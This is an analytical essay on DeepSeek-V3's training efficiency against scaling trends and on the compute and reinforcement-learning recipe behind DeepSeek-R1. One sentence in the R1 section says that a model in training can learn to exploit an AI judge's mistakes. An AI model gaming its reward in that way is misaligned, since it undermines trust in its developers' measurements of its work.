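DeepSeek says little about V3's training text. It used a larger share of mathematics and programming than it had for V3's predecessor, DeepSeek-V2, added more languages and removed more repetition. The company also rearranged a tenth of the documents so that the model would learn to fill in text missing from the middle of a passage. It doesn't give the sources or the proportions, and none of its published ablations tests a change in the data.

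The benchmark tables in the DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report contain indirect evidence about V3's training data. The larger test model without multi-token prediction was almost the same size as DeepSeek-V2, with 20.9 billion active parameters against 21 billion. V2 had trained on far more text, had a much lower loss on the Pile (0.606 against 0.658), and scored 11 points higher on MMLU. Yet the test model scored slightly higher on HumanEval, 44.5% against 43.3%, and came within 5 points of V2 on MATH. Because it was worse at predicting general text but about as good at programming, it had probably learned from text with more code in it. DeepSeek doesn't say what data the test model used, but V3's newer mix is the likely explanation.

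Qwen2.5's dense models also beat the Llama models by a wide margin on mathematics. Data is therefore the best candidate for the part of V3's benchmark lead that sparsity doesn't explain. However, data's share is estimated by subtracting sparsity's share from the total, so any error in the sparsity estimate carries over to it. Text written by other AI models may also account for some of the remaining lead.

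### Whether the gains depend on scale

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* distinguishes compute-independent innovations, which help models of any size by a similar factor, from compute-dependent ones, which help little or even do harm until a developer uses a lot of compute. Josephson (2025), a co-author of the paper, argues in the summary *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that V3's most important innovations were compute-dependent and "work best at scale". If so, restricting a company's access to chips would also make it harder for the company to find and test such innovations.

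The team's experiments provide only weak support. They trained models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters and compared how much compute each technique saved. Two attention methods they classed as compute-dependent had multipliers of 0.67 and 0.52 on the smaller model and 0.93 and 0.96 on the larger, so they did less harm on the larger model but still didn't help. The multiplier for a combination of three techniques classed as compute-independent fell from 3.5 to 1.8, so its savings also varied with scale. The experiments didn't include mixture-of-experts layers or V3's other main innovations.

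The law from Tian and colleagues is better evidence, and it supports a milder version of the claim. Under this law, V3's design has a multiplier of 3 even at 3 × 10^18 FLOP, and the multiplier grows by about 25% with each tenfold increase in compute. A developer could therefore discover the benefit with small models and would gain more from it in large ones. DeepSeek tested its techniques on small models before the full run. Josephson reports that the researcher Tom Davidson raised a similar objection: developers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson replies that the "small" experiments of leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, more than most independent researchers have.

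This means that compute-based estimates can't use a single multiplier for the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense ones. An analyst who measures the advantage on small models and applies it to a large one will underestimate the large model's capability.

DeepSeek's recipe may also be more efficient than V3's results suggest, because DeepSeek didn't train V3 compute-optimally. At 400 tokens per active parameter, V3 used more training compute than it needed to reach its loss. Tian and colleagues also fitted the best split of compute between model size and training data for a design somewhat less sparse than V3. At V3's compute, their formula gives about 99 billion active parameters and 5.5 trillion tokens, while DeepSeek used 37 billion and 14.8 trillion.

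The refitted Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of how much compute V3 could have saved with a better balance between model size and training text. If Ant Group's split between the two is best, a balanced model could have matched V3's loss with about 70% of its compute. If the split for dense models is best, the figure is about 45%. The saving may be smaller, since V3 is sparser than either design and sparser models seem to benefit from more text. DeepSeek trained only one full-size model, so its results can't show how well a balanced version would do, or how much the recipe would gain from as much compute as Llama 405B used.

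## Was DeepSeek-V3 ahead of the trend in efficiency?

DeepSeek-V3 was well ahead of the trend when judged against Llama 3.1 405B, but close to it when judged against Alibaba's Qwen2.5 or OpenAI's GPT-4. The training compute needed for a given capability falls every year, by a factor of 3 to 60 according to the main estimates. Allowing for five months of progress at those rates raises the Llama-based estimate of V3's MMLU score from 75% to 78–83%, which is below its actual score of 87.1%. Allowing for three months of progress puts the Qwen2.5-based estimate at 84–88%, which includes the actual score.

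If efficiency improves 3× a year, a new model needs a third of the compute that an equally capable model needed a year earlier. At a yearly rate of r, the expected reduction in compute after t years is a factor of r^t.

### How researchers measure the rate

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability level that some model has already reached. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best models that comes from better methods rather than more compute. Catch-up may be faster because followers can train on the leader's outputs and know the goal is attainable. It is also easier to measure, because measuring frontier progress requires guessing what old methods would have achieved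 with far more compute. V3 mostly matched levels that other companies' models had already reached, so the catch-up rate is the relevant one.

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text, and fitted a version of the Chinchilla loss formula in which parameters and data become more effective each year:

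N_eff = N × e^(g_N × t) and D_eff = D × e^(g_D × t)

In this equation, t is the time in years, and g_N and g_D are the rates at which better methods increase the value of each parameter and each token. Since compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at the rate g_N + g_D. The fit implies that the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This equals an efficiency gain of 2.7× a year, usually rounded to 3×, with an interval of 1.8× to 6.3×. The estimate leaves out gains from post-training because it is based only on how well models predict text.

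Ho, Denain and colleagues used benchmarks instead. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale, then modelled each model's capability as

capability = k × log(compute) + b

where k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k from three generations of Llama models, because Meta had trained several sizes of each with similar methods. Once k is known, b can be calculated for every other model and tracked over time. This gives a rate of 6× a year, with 95% intervals that run from 2× to 50× depending on the model family. Fitting everything at once by ordinary least squares gives 20×.

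Scher's method is simpler. He took scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models from 2023 to 2025. At each score level, he picked the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to their compute over time. Across levels, the median fall in compute was 16× a year. An average weighted toward the levels he trusted most was about 60× a year. The individual levels ranged from 2× to 30,000×, and Scher's overall guess is 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

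One objection to Scher's result was that it depended on Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, which used a lot of compute for their capability and so make later models look efficient by comparison. When he removed both, the weighted average fell only to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. An inefficient model can still distort the estimate for a single score level. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched Grok 3's level about a week later with far less estimated compute, and that difference can't be the result of a week's progress.

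### V3 against Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4

Llama 3.1 405B came out five months before V3 and used 11.5 times as much compute. GPT-4 came out 21 months before V3 and used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or six times as much as V3.

| Rate of progress | Expected saving against Llama 3.1 405B | Expected saving against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 1.6 | 6.8 |
| 6× a year | 2.1 | 23 |
| 16× a year | 3.2 | 128 |
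| 60× a year | 5.5 | 1,300 |
| V3's actual saving | 11.5 | 6 |

Compared with Llama, V3 saved more compute than even the fastest rate predicts. The saving was 11.5-fold in five months, which would take a steady trend of about 350× a year. Compared with GPT-4, V3's saving was almost exactly what 3× a year predicts and well below what the faster rates predict.

Comparing V3 with the original GPT-4 understates V3's efficiency, because V3 was more capable. DeepSeek presented it as comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the scale from Ho, Denain and colleagues, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.97. The best models' scores rose by about 0.55 a year. If their training compute grew about fourfold a year and algorithmic progress made compute six times as effective each year, a gain of 0.55 corresponds to about 25 times as much effective compute.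 On that basis, matching GPT-4o with GPT-4's methods would have taken 2.7 times GPT-4's compute, and matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have taken 8.6 times.

If DeepSeek's comparison is right, V3's real saving against GPT-4 was therefore between 16-fold and 52-fold, assuming progress of 6× a year. The saving expected at that rate, 23-fold, falls inside this range. At 3× a year, the same calculation gives a real saving of 13-fold to 33-fold, which is two to five times the expected 6.8-fold. V3 was on the trend if progress runs at 6× a year, and moderately ahead of it if progress runs at 3×.

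OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute, so the figure of 2 × 10^25 FLOP is an uncertain outside estimate. If GPT-4 used a third of that, all these savings would be a third as large.

### Which baseline is fair

Comparing two models released a few months apart is a poor way to measure the rate of progress, because companies can differ in efficiency by much more than a few months of progress. Anson Ho gives an extreme example in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. At that pace, the compute needed for the same performance would fall about 240 million-fold (5^12) in a year, and nobody believes training methods improved that fast. The gap arose because OpenAI was more efficient than xAI.

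Llama 3.1 405B has the same weakness when used as a baseline. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B two months after Llama and trained it with about a fifth of the compute. In DeepSeek's own tests, Qwen2.5-72B scored slightly higher than Llama 405B on MMLU and clearly higher on MATH. Most of the apparent jump in efficiency therefore came before V3, and that part was too large to be explained by two months of general progress.

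Qwen2.5 is a better baseline because its models were recent and efficient, and their compute can be calculated from published figures. V3's efficiency multiplier against the Qwen line was 2 to 3. Three months of progress would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.3 if efficiency improved 3× a year, and by 2.8 if it improved 60× a year. V3 was at most modestly ahead of Qwen2.5, and the gap is small enough that the choice of tests could explain it.

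The next table applies the correction to V3's MMLU score. It shows the score on each reference line at V3's compute multiplied by the expected saving.

| Rate of progress | Estimate from the Llama 3.1 line | Estimate from the Qwen2.5 line |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 75.4 | 82.9 |
| 3× a year | 77.6 | 84.4 |
| 6× a year | 78.9 | 85.3 |
| 16× a year | 80.7 | 86.5 |
| 60× a year | 82.9 | 87.9 |

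If the Qwen line is lowered to match DeepSeek's stricter test results, its corrected estimates range from 83.2% to 86.9%, just below V3's score of 87.1%. Changing the baseline from Llama to Qwen, with no correction, raises the estimate by as much as correcting the Llama line at 60× a year.

How far V3 was ahead of the trend also depends on how capability is measured. The 3× a year rate describes the compute needed to predict text, and on that measure V3's multiplier against Llama was only about 3 to 9. That exceeds the 1.6 expected from the trend by a factor of 2 to 6, compared with 15 to 23 on the three benchmarks with DeepSeek's test results.

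### Amodei's essay and the debate over a break in the trend

The best-known argument that V3 was on the trend came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of DeepSeek's US competitors. His essay of 29 January 2025, which Willison (2025) shared in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, describes each improvement as a "compute multiplier" that lets a company reach the same result for less money. Amodei writes that companies often find multipliers of about 1.2×, sometimes about 2×, and very occasionally about 10×. His team had estimated in 2020 that algorithmic progress ran at 1.68× a year, and he guessed that the rate had since risen to about 4×.

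According to Kowatek's *Anthropic's CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*, Amodei described V3 as "close to the performance of U.S. models 7-10 months older" at a much lower cost. If efficiency improves 4× a year, a model that matches one from 7 to 10 months earlier should need 2.2 to 3.2 times less compute. McKay's *Anthropic's CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls* reports that Amodei concluded DeepSeek's advances were in line with expected trends. Outsiders can't check that conclusion in FLOP, because Anthropic hasn't published the training compute of its models. Amodei also had a position to defend, since he supported export controls and DeepSeek's success had led many people to doubt them.

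Amodei's figure of 4× may be too high for a test based on training compute, because his multipliers include running a model more efficiently on the hardware, which reduces cost but not the number of operations. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a sceptical essay, shows how this can lead to double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilisation drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. The company may count a multiplier of 1.5, although each FLOP produces no more capability than before. The essay also objects that 4× a year for seven years would make 16,000×, which it considers implausible for algorithms alone. That objection is weaker, because Amodei gave 4× as the current rate and a much lower one for 2020.

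An Epoch AI newsletter written soon after R1's release also argued that V3's improvement should not be seen as "highly unusual". It described V3 as one example of a long trend of efficiency gains, which it put at about 3× a year for pre-training. But it compared V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier. A trend of 3× a year accounts for only a 1.6-fold saving over that period, and V3's saving was tenfold. The newsletter's conclusion is easier to defend if V3 is compared with Qwen2.5 or GPT-4.

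People who saw DeepSeek-V3 as a break with the past rarely said what rate of efficiency improvement they had expected. The same newsletter reports that many commentators expected DeepSeek's efficiency to reduce demand for advanced chips. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because engineers with few chips work harder to use them efficiently. This could explain why a Chinese company would be ahead of the trend, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek was. The strongest evidence for a break is the 11.5-fold saving in training compute compared with Llama, and Qwen2.5 had already achieved a large part of that.

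### Why the rates themselves are doubtful

All these tests compare V3 with a rate that researchers know only roughly. Across the studies Anson Ho collected, the uncertainty ranges run from 1.1× to 300× a year. Ho also points out that the 2024 estimate, on which he was lead author, wrongly assumes that all companies have equally good methods at any given time. The assumption clearly fails for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, and Parker Whitfill, another researcher, has argued that it could make the estimated rate several times too high or too low.

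Few models can be used to estimate the trend, because outsiders need to know a model's compute, its release date and its score on a test that old and new models share. Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish their compute, and most benchmarks become too easy within a few years. The 6× estimate depends heavily on k, which is determined from only 12 models in the Llama families. The 3× estimate uses more models, but Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues note that the total gain it implies, about 22,000-fold over nine years, is an extrapolation. They saw no gain even half that large in their data.

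Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may be better training text. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that the term is misleading because it covers everything that compute doesn't explain. Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by training small models with public recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. With 10^19 FLOP, the newest text reduced the compute needed 12-fold compared with the oldest, and the newest recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. Together, newer text and recipes improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years.

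Their result depends on the test, an average of ten fairly easy benchmarks. Models trained on a collection rich in code or mathematics would do better on harder tests in those subjects. A general rate of progress therefore predicts scores on a particular benchmark poorly. An analyst who corrected V3's MATH score with a rate measured on encyclopedia text would miss most of the gain from training on more mathematics. Because the models were small, the result also doesn't show whether careful filtering helps as much at V3's scale. Patel and Han suspect it helps less, because large models can train on more low-quality text without harm.

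In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the efficiency gains of 2012–2023 by experiment. They compared the transformer, the design used in today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one, so its advantage grew with scale. Most of the smaller improvements they tested saved less than half the compute, whatever the scale.

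The known improvements add up to a 3,360-fold efficiency gain, or 2.1× a year, when extrapolated to the training compute typical of 2023. The move to transformers and Chinchilla's better balance between parameters and data account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Much of the measured progress may therefore come from using a few old ideas with more compute, not from a steady supply of new ones. The extrapolation is long, since all the test models had fewer than 30 million parameters.

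If efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who adds mixture-of-experts layers to a transformer and then trains ever larger versions of it. The developer's efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at a constant factor of two relative to a dense transformer, so the rate of progress against that baseline is zero. V3's advantage over Llama 405B comes largely from the same kind of change, a one-time gain from adopting a sparse design. Dividing that gain by the five months between the two models gives a rate that should not be expected to continue.

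Ho's own best guess, which includes post-training, is 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. He thinks better data and scale-dependent gains both matter but doubts that either fully explains such a fast rate.

### The error range of a corrected estimate

An estimate corrected for algorithmic progress has at least two sources of error. First, the assumed rate of progress may be wrong, and this error grows with the age of the reference models. Given Ho's range, the expected saving could be off by a factor of 5 in either direction after one year, and by a factor of 17 after 21 months. Second, models released at the same time differ in efficiency. Mertens and colleagues found a spread among major developers' models that corresponds to a factor of 6.4 in either direction for the middle 80%.

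If the two errors are independent, we can combine the logarithms of these factors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

| Age of the reference models | Central estimate of the saving | 80% range from the rate alone | 80% range from both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 2.6 | 1.3–5.1 | 0.4–19 |
| 12 months | 10 | 2–50 | 0.9–120 |
| 21 months | 56 | 3.4–940 | 1.9–1,600 |

Even with recent reference models, a corrected estimate is therefore uncertain by a factor of about 7 in either direction. With year-old models the factor is about 12, and with models as old as GPT-4 was when V3 came out, it is about 29. The range is wider still if the baseline is a single model, such as Llama 405B, because that model may itself be unusually efficient or inefficient.

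The Llama line gives a corrected estimate of 80% for V3's MMLU score, with an 80% range of 70% to 87%. V3 scored 87.1%, at the very top of that range. An analyst who had stated this range in December 2024 would have found V3's result surprising but not impossible. The range is also wide enough to include Llama 3.1 70B's 79.3% and Llama 3.1 405B's 85.2%, though the 405B model used six times as much compute as the 70B model.

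## How much compute produced DeepSeek-R1's reasoning gains?

DeepSeek used about 147,000 GPU-hours to turn V3's base model into R1, 5% of what it had used to train V3. Reinforcement learning (RL) raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition for secondary-school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%. A scaling law based on total training compute would have predicted a gain of less than one percentage point. The gain took little compute partly because the base model could already solve many such problems some of the time. The trained model also writes much longer answers, which shifts some of the compute from training to use.

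### How the reinforcement learning works

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained two models. The first, R1-Zero, learned to reason through reinforcement learning (RL) alone, and the second, R1, combined RL with worked examples. To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek gave V3-Base questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic, and told it to write out its reasoning before the final answer. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and DeepSeek scored them with simple rules. A mathematics answer earned a reward of 1 if its final result matched the known solution and 0 if it didn't. For programming questions, software ran the code on test cases. A separate reward, with equal weight, encouraged the model to mark off its reasoning from its answer.

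DeepSeek did not grade the reasoning itself, and it avoided using AI models as judges for these questions because a model in training can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes.

The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the others to the same question. If answer i has reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

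Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct. Ignoring the formatting reward, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43 = 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
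|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 16 | 0 | none to penalize |

A rare success therefore has a large effect, while a question that the model always or never solves teaches it nothing.

For each group, the algorithm maximizes the average of

min(ρ_i × A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i) − β × D

Here ρ_i is the probability of answer i under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clip function keeps ρ_i between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in R1's first RL stage, so once a correct answer had become eleven times as likely, raising its probability further did not increase the objective. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β, which DeepSeek set to 0.001, is the weight of the penalty for moving. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest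 model every 400 steps, so the model could change a great deal over the full run.

The older standard algorithm, PPO, trains a second model, usually of similar size, to predict the reward from a partly written answer. GRPO doesn't use this second model, which saves memory and computation. The supplement to the *Nature* paper describes a test on a small DeepSeek model. PPO with its usual settings did much worse than GRPO on mathematics, but it did nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO made RL easier to run and reduced its computing requirements, but it probably didn't create the reasoning gain.

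### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and often mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek produced R1 in four further stages, with an intermediate model after each of the first three:

1. The team collected several thousand of R1-Zero's correct answers, had V3 and human annotators rewrite them in a readable style, and trained V3-Base on them. This gave Dev1.
2. RL on reasoning questions, with an extra reward for keeping to one language, turned Dev1 into Dev2.
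3. Dev2 wrote many answers to each of a large set of questions, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and trained V3-Base on the whole set to make Dev3.
4. A last round of RL, 1,700 steps long, produced R1. In the final 400 steps, DeepSeek added rewards from models trained to judge helpfulness and safety.

The table includes V3, the ordinary chat model that DeepSeek made from the same base. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions, LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, and AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers.

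| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 39.2 | 59.1 | 36.2 | 70.0 |
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 50.0 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | 59.0 | 66.1 | 57.5 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | 74.0 | 70.7 | 63.5 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | 78.1 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 62.1 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 87.6 |

Almost all of the gain in mathematics came from R1-Zero's training. The later stages mostly made the model more pleasant to use, though they also improved its programming ability. V3's score of 39.2% already reflects some RL, because an internal version of R1 generated much of the reasoning data used to train V3.

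### Rebuilding the $294,000

The $294,000 covers the training of R1-Zero and R1, each on 512 H800s, and the creation of training examples.

| Item | Calculation | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 chips × 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples | reported directly | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 chips × 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

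News reports sometimes attributed the total cost to the wrong run. A Reuters story that CTV News published gave the cost as $294,000 and then described R1's training as 80 hours on 512 chips, without mentioning R1-Zero's 198 hours. Dividing $294,000 by the GPU-hours in R1's 80-hour run gives about $7 per GPU-hour, but DeepSeek had assumed $2. At that rate, the 80 hours cost about $82,000. R1-Zero's cost should still count toward R1's, since DeepSeek used R1-Zero's answers to write R1's first training examples.

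The total also leaves out V3's training, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* and The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* pointed out. It excludes the preparatory A100 experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model too, for which DeepSeek gave no hours.

### What a scaling law would have predicted

If each extra GPU-hour had delivered as much compute as one in V3's pre-training, R1 would have used 5% more compute than V3. On the line fitted earlier to Llama 3.1's MATH scores, 5% more compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.02. That would raise an AIME score of 15.6% by 0.3 percentage points, whereas R1-Zero gained 62.3 points.

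The size of the error depends heavily on the benchmark. The next table estimates how much more compute would have produced R1's improvement over V3 on each benchmark. It uses the slope of the Llama line for MMLU and the slope that Mertens and colleagues found for MMLU-Pro. For AIME, it substitutes the Llama slope for MATH.

| Benchmark | V3 | R1 | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
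| MMLU | 88.5 | 90.8 | 2.5 times |
| MMLU-Pro | 75.9 | 84.0 | 4.4 times |
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 79.8 | about 110 times |

The AIME figure is very rough, because scores on a harder test may rise faster with compute than scores on MATH do. If the slope for AIME were twice as steep, the equivalent increase in compute would be about tenfold. Even so, no single multiplier describes R1. An analyst who multiplied training compute by 3 to account for reasoning training would have been about right on MMLU and far too low on competition mathematics.

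### Why the hours convert badly into FLOP

GPU-hours overstate how much arithmetic the RL involved. In pre-training, a chip processes thousands of tokens of existing text at once. In RL, the model must first write its answers one token at a time, and the chips must read its parameters from memory again for each token. The system also spends time waiting for the longest answer in each batch, running the code the model has written, and moving models in and out of memory between stages.

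Epoch AI made the first detailed estimate of R1's RL compute soon after the model's release. It assumed 4 FLOP per active parameter to generate each token and another 4 to train on it. Generation takes more than the usual 2 FLOP because V3's attention method requires a lot of arithmetic on long passages. DeepSeek's January 2025 preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*, didn't give the number of answers per step, so Epoch AI used the settings from earlier DeepSeek work, which were 1,024 questions with 64 answers each. With about 8,000 steps and an average of 4,000 tokens per answer, it estimated 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP for R1-Zero, about a fifth of V3's pre-training compute.

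The *Nature* paper later reported that DeepSeek used 32 questions per step, with 16 answers each, for 10,400 steps. That makes 5.3 million answers, about a hundredth of Epoch AI's number. DeepSeek didn't publish the answers' average length, so the table applies Epoch AI's formula to three possible values. It compares the results with the compute R1-Zero's 101,000 GPU-hours could have produced at the H800's 16-bit peak speed.

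| Average answer (tokens) | RL compute for R1-Zero (FLOP) | Share of V3's pre-training compute | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.6 × 10^22 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 8,000 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 0.4% | 3% |
| 16,000 | 2.5 × 10^22 | 0.8% | 7% |

The formula leaves out some extra passes through the model, which might add about 50% to the compute. The number of answers could also be smaller than assumed. Guo and colleagues describe the run as 1.6 passes through the questions, which implies about 208,000 questions, but their supplement lists fewer than 90,000 reasoning questions. Even with these uncertainties, R1-Zero's RL probably took around 1% or less of V3's training compute, although it took almost 4% as many GPU-hours.

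Waiting for long answers could explain much of why utilisation was only a few percent. DeepSeek generated answers in batches of 8,192, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer until step 8,200 and 65,536 after that. If at least one answer in every batch reached the limit, and the model wrote 50 tokens per second, the speed at which DeepSeek served R1 to customers, writing those longest answers would take 143 of the 198 hours. Most chips would do little work for much of that time.

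The hardware figures also rule out Epoch AI's original estimate of 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP. To do that much computation in the reported time, the chips would have had to average 85% of their 8-bit peak, whereas V3's pre-training reached about 18%. Epoch AI's cost estimate for R1's RL was much closer, at about $1 million, or 3.4 times what DeepSeek later reported. Epoch AI had greatly overestimated both the number of answers generated in training and the chips' utilisation, and the two errors partly cancelled.

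Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's total compute at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is close to the sum of V3's pre-training compute and the early RL estimate. With the published settings, the total would be nearer 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The difference hardly matters for a scaling law, since V3 accounts for most of the compute in both totals.

The same newsletter gives a "speculative guesstimate" of 4 × 10^25 FLOP for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which is about ten times the compute for R1. In DeepSeek's comparison, R1 roughly matched o1, scoring higher on five of eleven measures, including AIME (79.8% against 79.2%), but it was well behind on SimpleQA's factual questions (30.1% against 47.0%). The o1 estimate assumes that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training. The tenfold gap is therefore a guess about the two base models,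 and it can't show whether DeepSeek's RL was more efficient than OpenAI's.

### How much the base model contributed

RL worked cheaply on V3-Base because the model already succeeded often enough to learn from its own attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a question, the probability that a group of 16 answers includes at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^16

When p is 15.6%, V3-Base's average on AIME before RL, a group has a 93% chance of being useful. For a weaker model with p = 0.1%, the chance is 1.6%, so that model would have to write almost 60 times as many answers to get the same number of useful groups. These figures are only illustrations, because real questions vary in difficulty, but they show why Epoch AI thinks getting a strong base model is most of the difficulty in making this kind of RL work.

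Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. The AIME result fits either account, because it measures the chance of success on one attempt. Training could have taught R1-Zero to solve new problems, or it could have raised the success rate on problems V3-Base could already solve from one in six attempts to nearly all of them. A better test would give the base model hundreds of attempts at the problems that only the trained model solves on the first attempt.

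DeepSeek's other results suggest that the second account explains much of the gain. R1-Zero scored 30.3% on SimpleQA, compared with 20.1% for V3-Base. Practice on mathematics, code, science and logic can hardly have taught it the obscure facts in that test, so it was probably making better use of facts it had already learned, although differences in how DeepSeek prompted the two models may also have contributed. DeepSeek made Dev3 by training V3-Base two or three times over on about 4.3 billion tokens of examples, which took less than 0.1% of V3's training compute. Dev3 scored 78.1% on AIME without any RL of its own. Such brief training seems more likely to have drawn on skills V3-Base already had than to have created them.

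R1-Zero's behaviour changed during RL in ways nobody had programmed. Words associated with checking and correcting, such as "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as common over its training. The word "wait" was almost absent at first and became frequent only after step 8,000. Guo and colleagues see this as the model developing reasoning strategies for itself. But they also state in their supplement that V3-Base's pre-training text included a large amount of worked reasoning, some of it in web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models. V3-Base may therefore have already stopped to check its work, though rarely, before RL.

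If RL mostly brought out abilities V3-Base already had, most of R1's capability came from V3's pre-training compute, and V3-Base's low AIME score understated what that compute had produced. In that case, the compute-based estimate failed because base-model scores are a poor measure of what a model can do after suitable training.

### The compute spent on each answer

R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, though DeepSeek never rewarded length. Longer reasoning let the model check its work and try other methods, which earned it more rewards. When DeepSeek raised the length limit at step 8,200, answer length and scores both jumped.

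All this computation happens when someone uses the model, so training compute doesn't include it. Generating an 8,000-token answer takes about 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP by Epoch AI's formula. A 500-token answer from V3 takes 3.7 × 10^13 FLOP, about a thirtieth as much, at the usual 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. If R1-Zero's training answers also averaged 8,000 tokens, generating roughly 11 million of the longer answers would use as much compute as all of its RL. A popular service could generate that many in a short time.

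The amount of extra compute varies with the task. The examples that DeepSeek used to train Dev3 averaged 7,400 tokens for programming and 6,100 for mathematics, but only 1,400 for general requests. Users can also use more compute to improve accuracy by asking a question several times and taking the most common answer, which raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* tried to separate the benefit of reasoning training from that of longer thinking, using Anthropic's Claude models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its extended-thinking mode multiplies its output by another 10 to 20. Both the total gain and the share due to training changed with the amount of thinking allowed. A compute multiplier for a reasoning model is therefore hard to interpret without a stated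 limit on answer length. R1's published scores were measured with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer.

### Whether so cheap a gain can be repeated

Other developers have achieved the same gain. *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that several companies built reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes with several times less training compute. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the *Nature* paper, told *Scientific American* that other laboratories' replications suggest DeepSeek's recipe works without copying OpenAI's reasoning.

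Getting a second gain of the same size from the same model is harder. RL was cheap for R1 because DeepSeek was starting from almost none. Ten times as much RL would take about 1.5 million GPU-hours, half of what V3 took, and cost $2.9 million. A hundred times as much would cost $29 million, five times the price of V3's training. Developers were already scaling up RL quickly in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, OpenAI used ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1, a figure that almost certainly refers to reasoning training, and released o3 only four months later. Two increases of that size would take RL from a tiny fraction of R1's budget to the largest part of it, and the increase would then be visible in total training compute.

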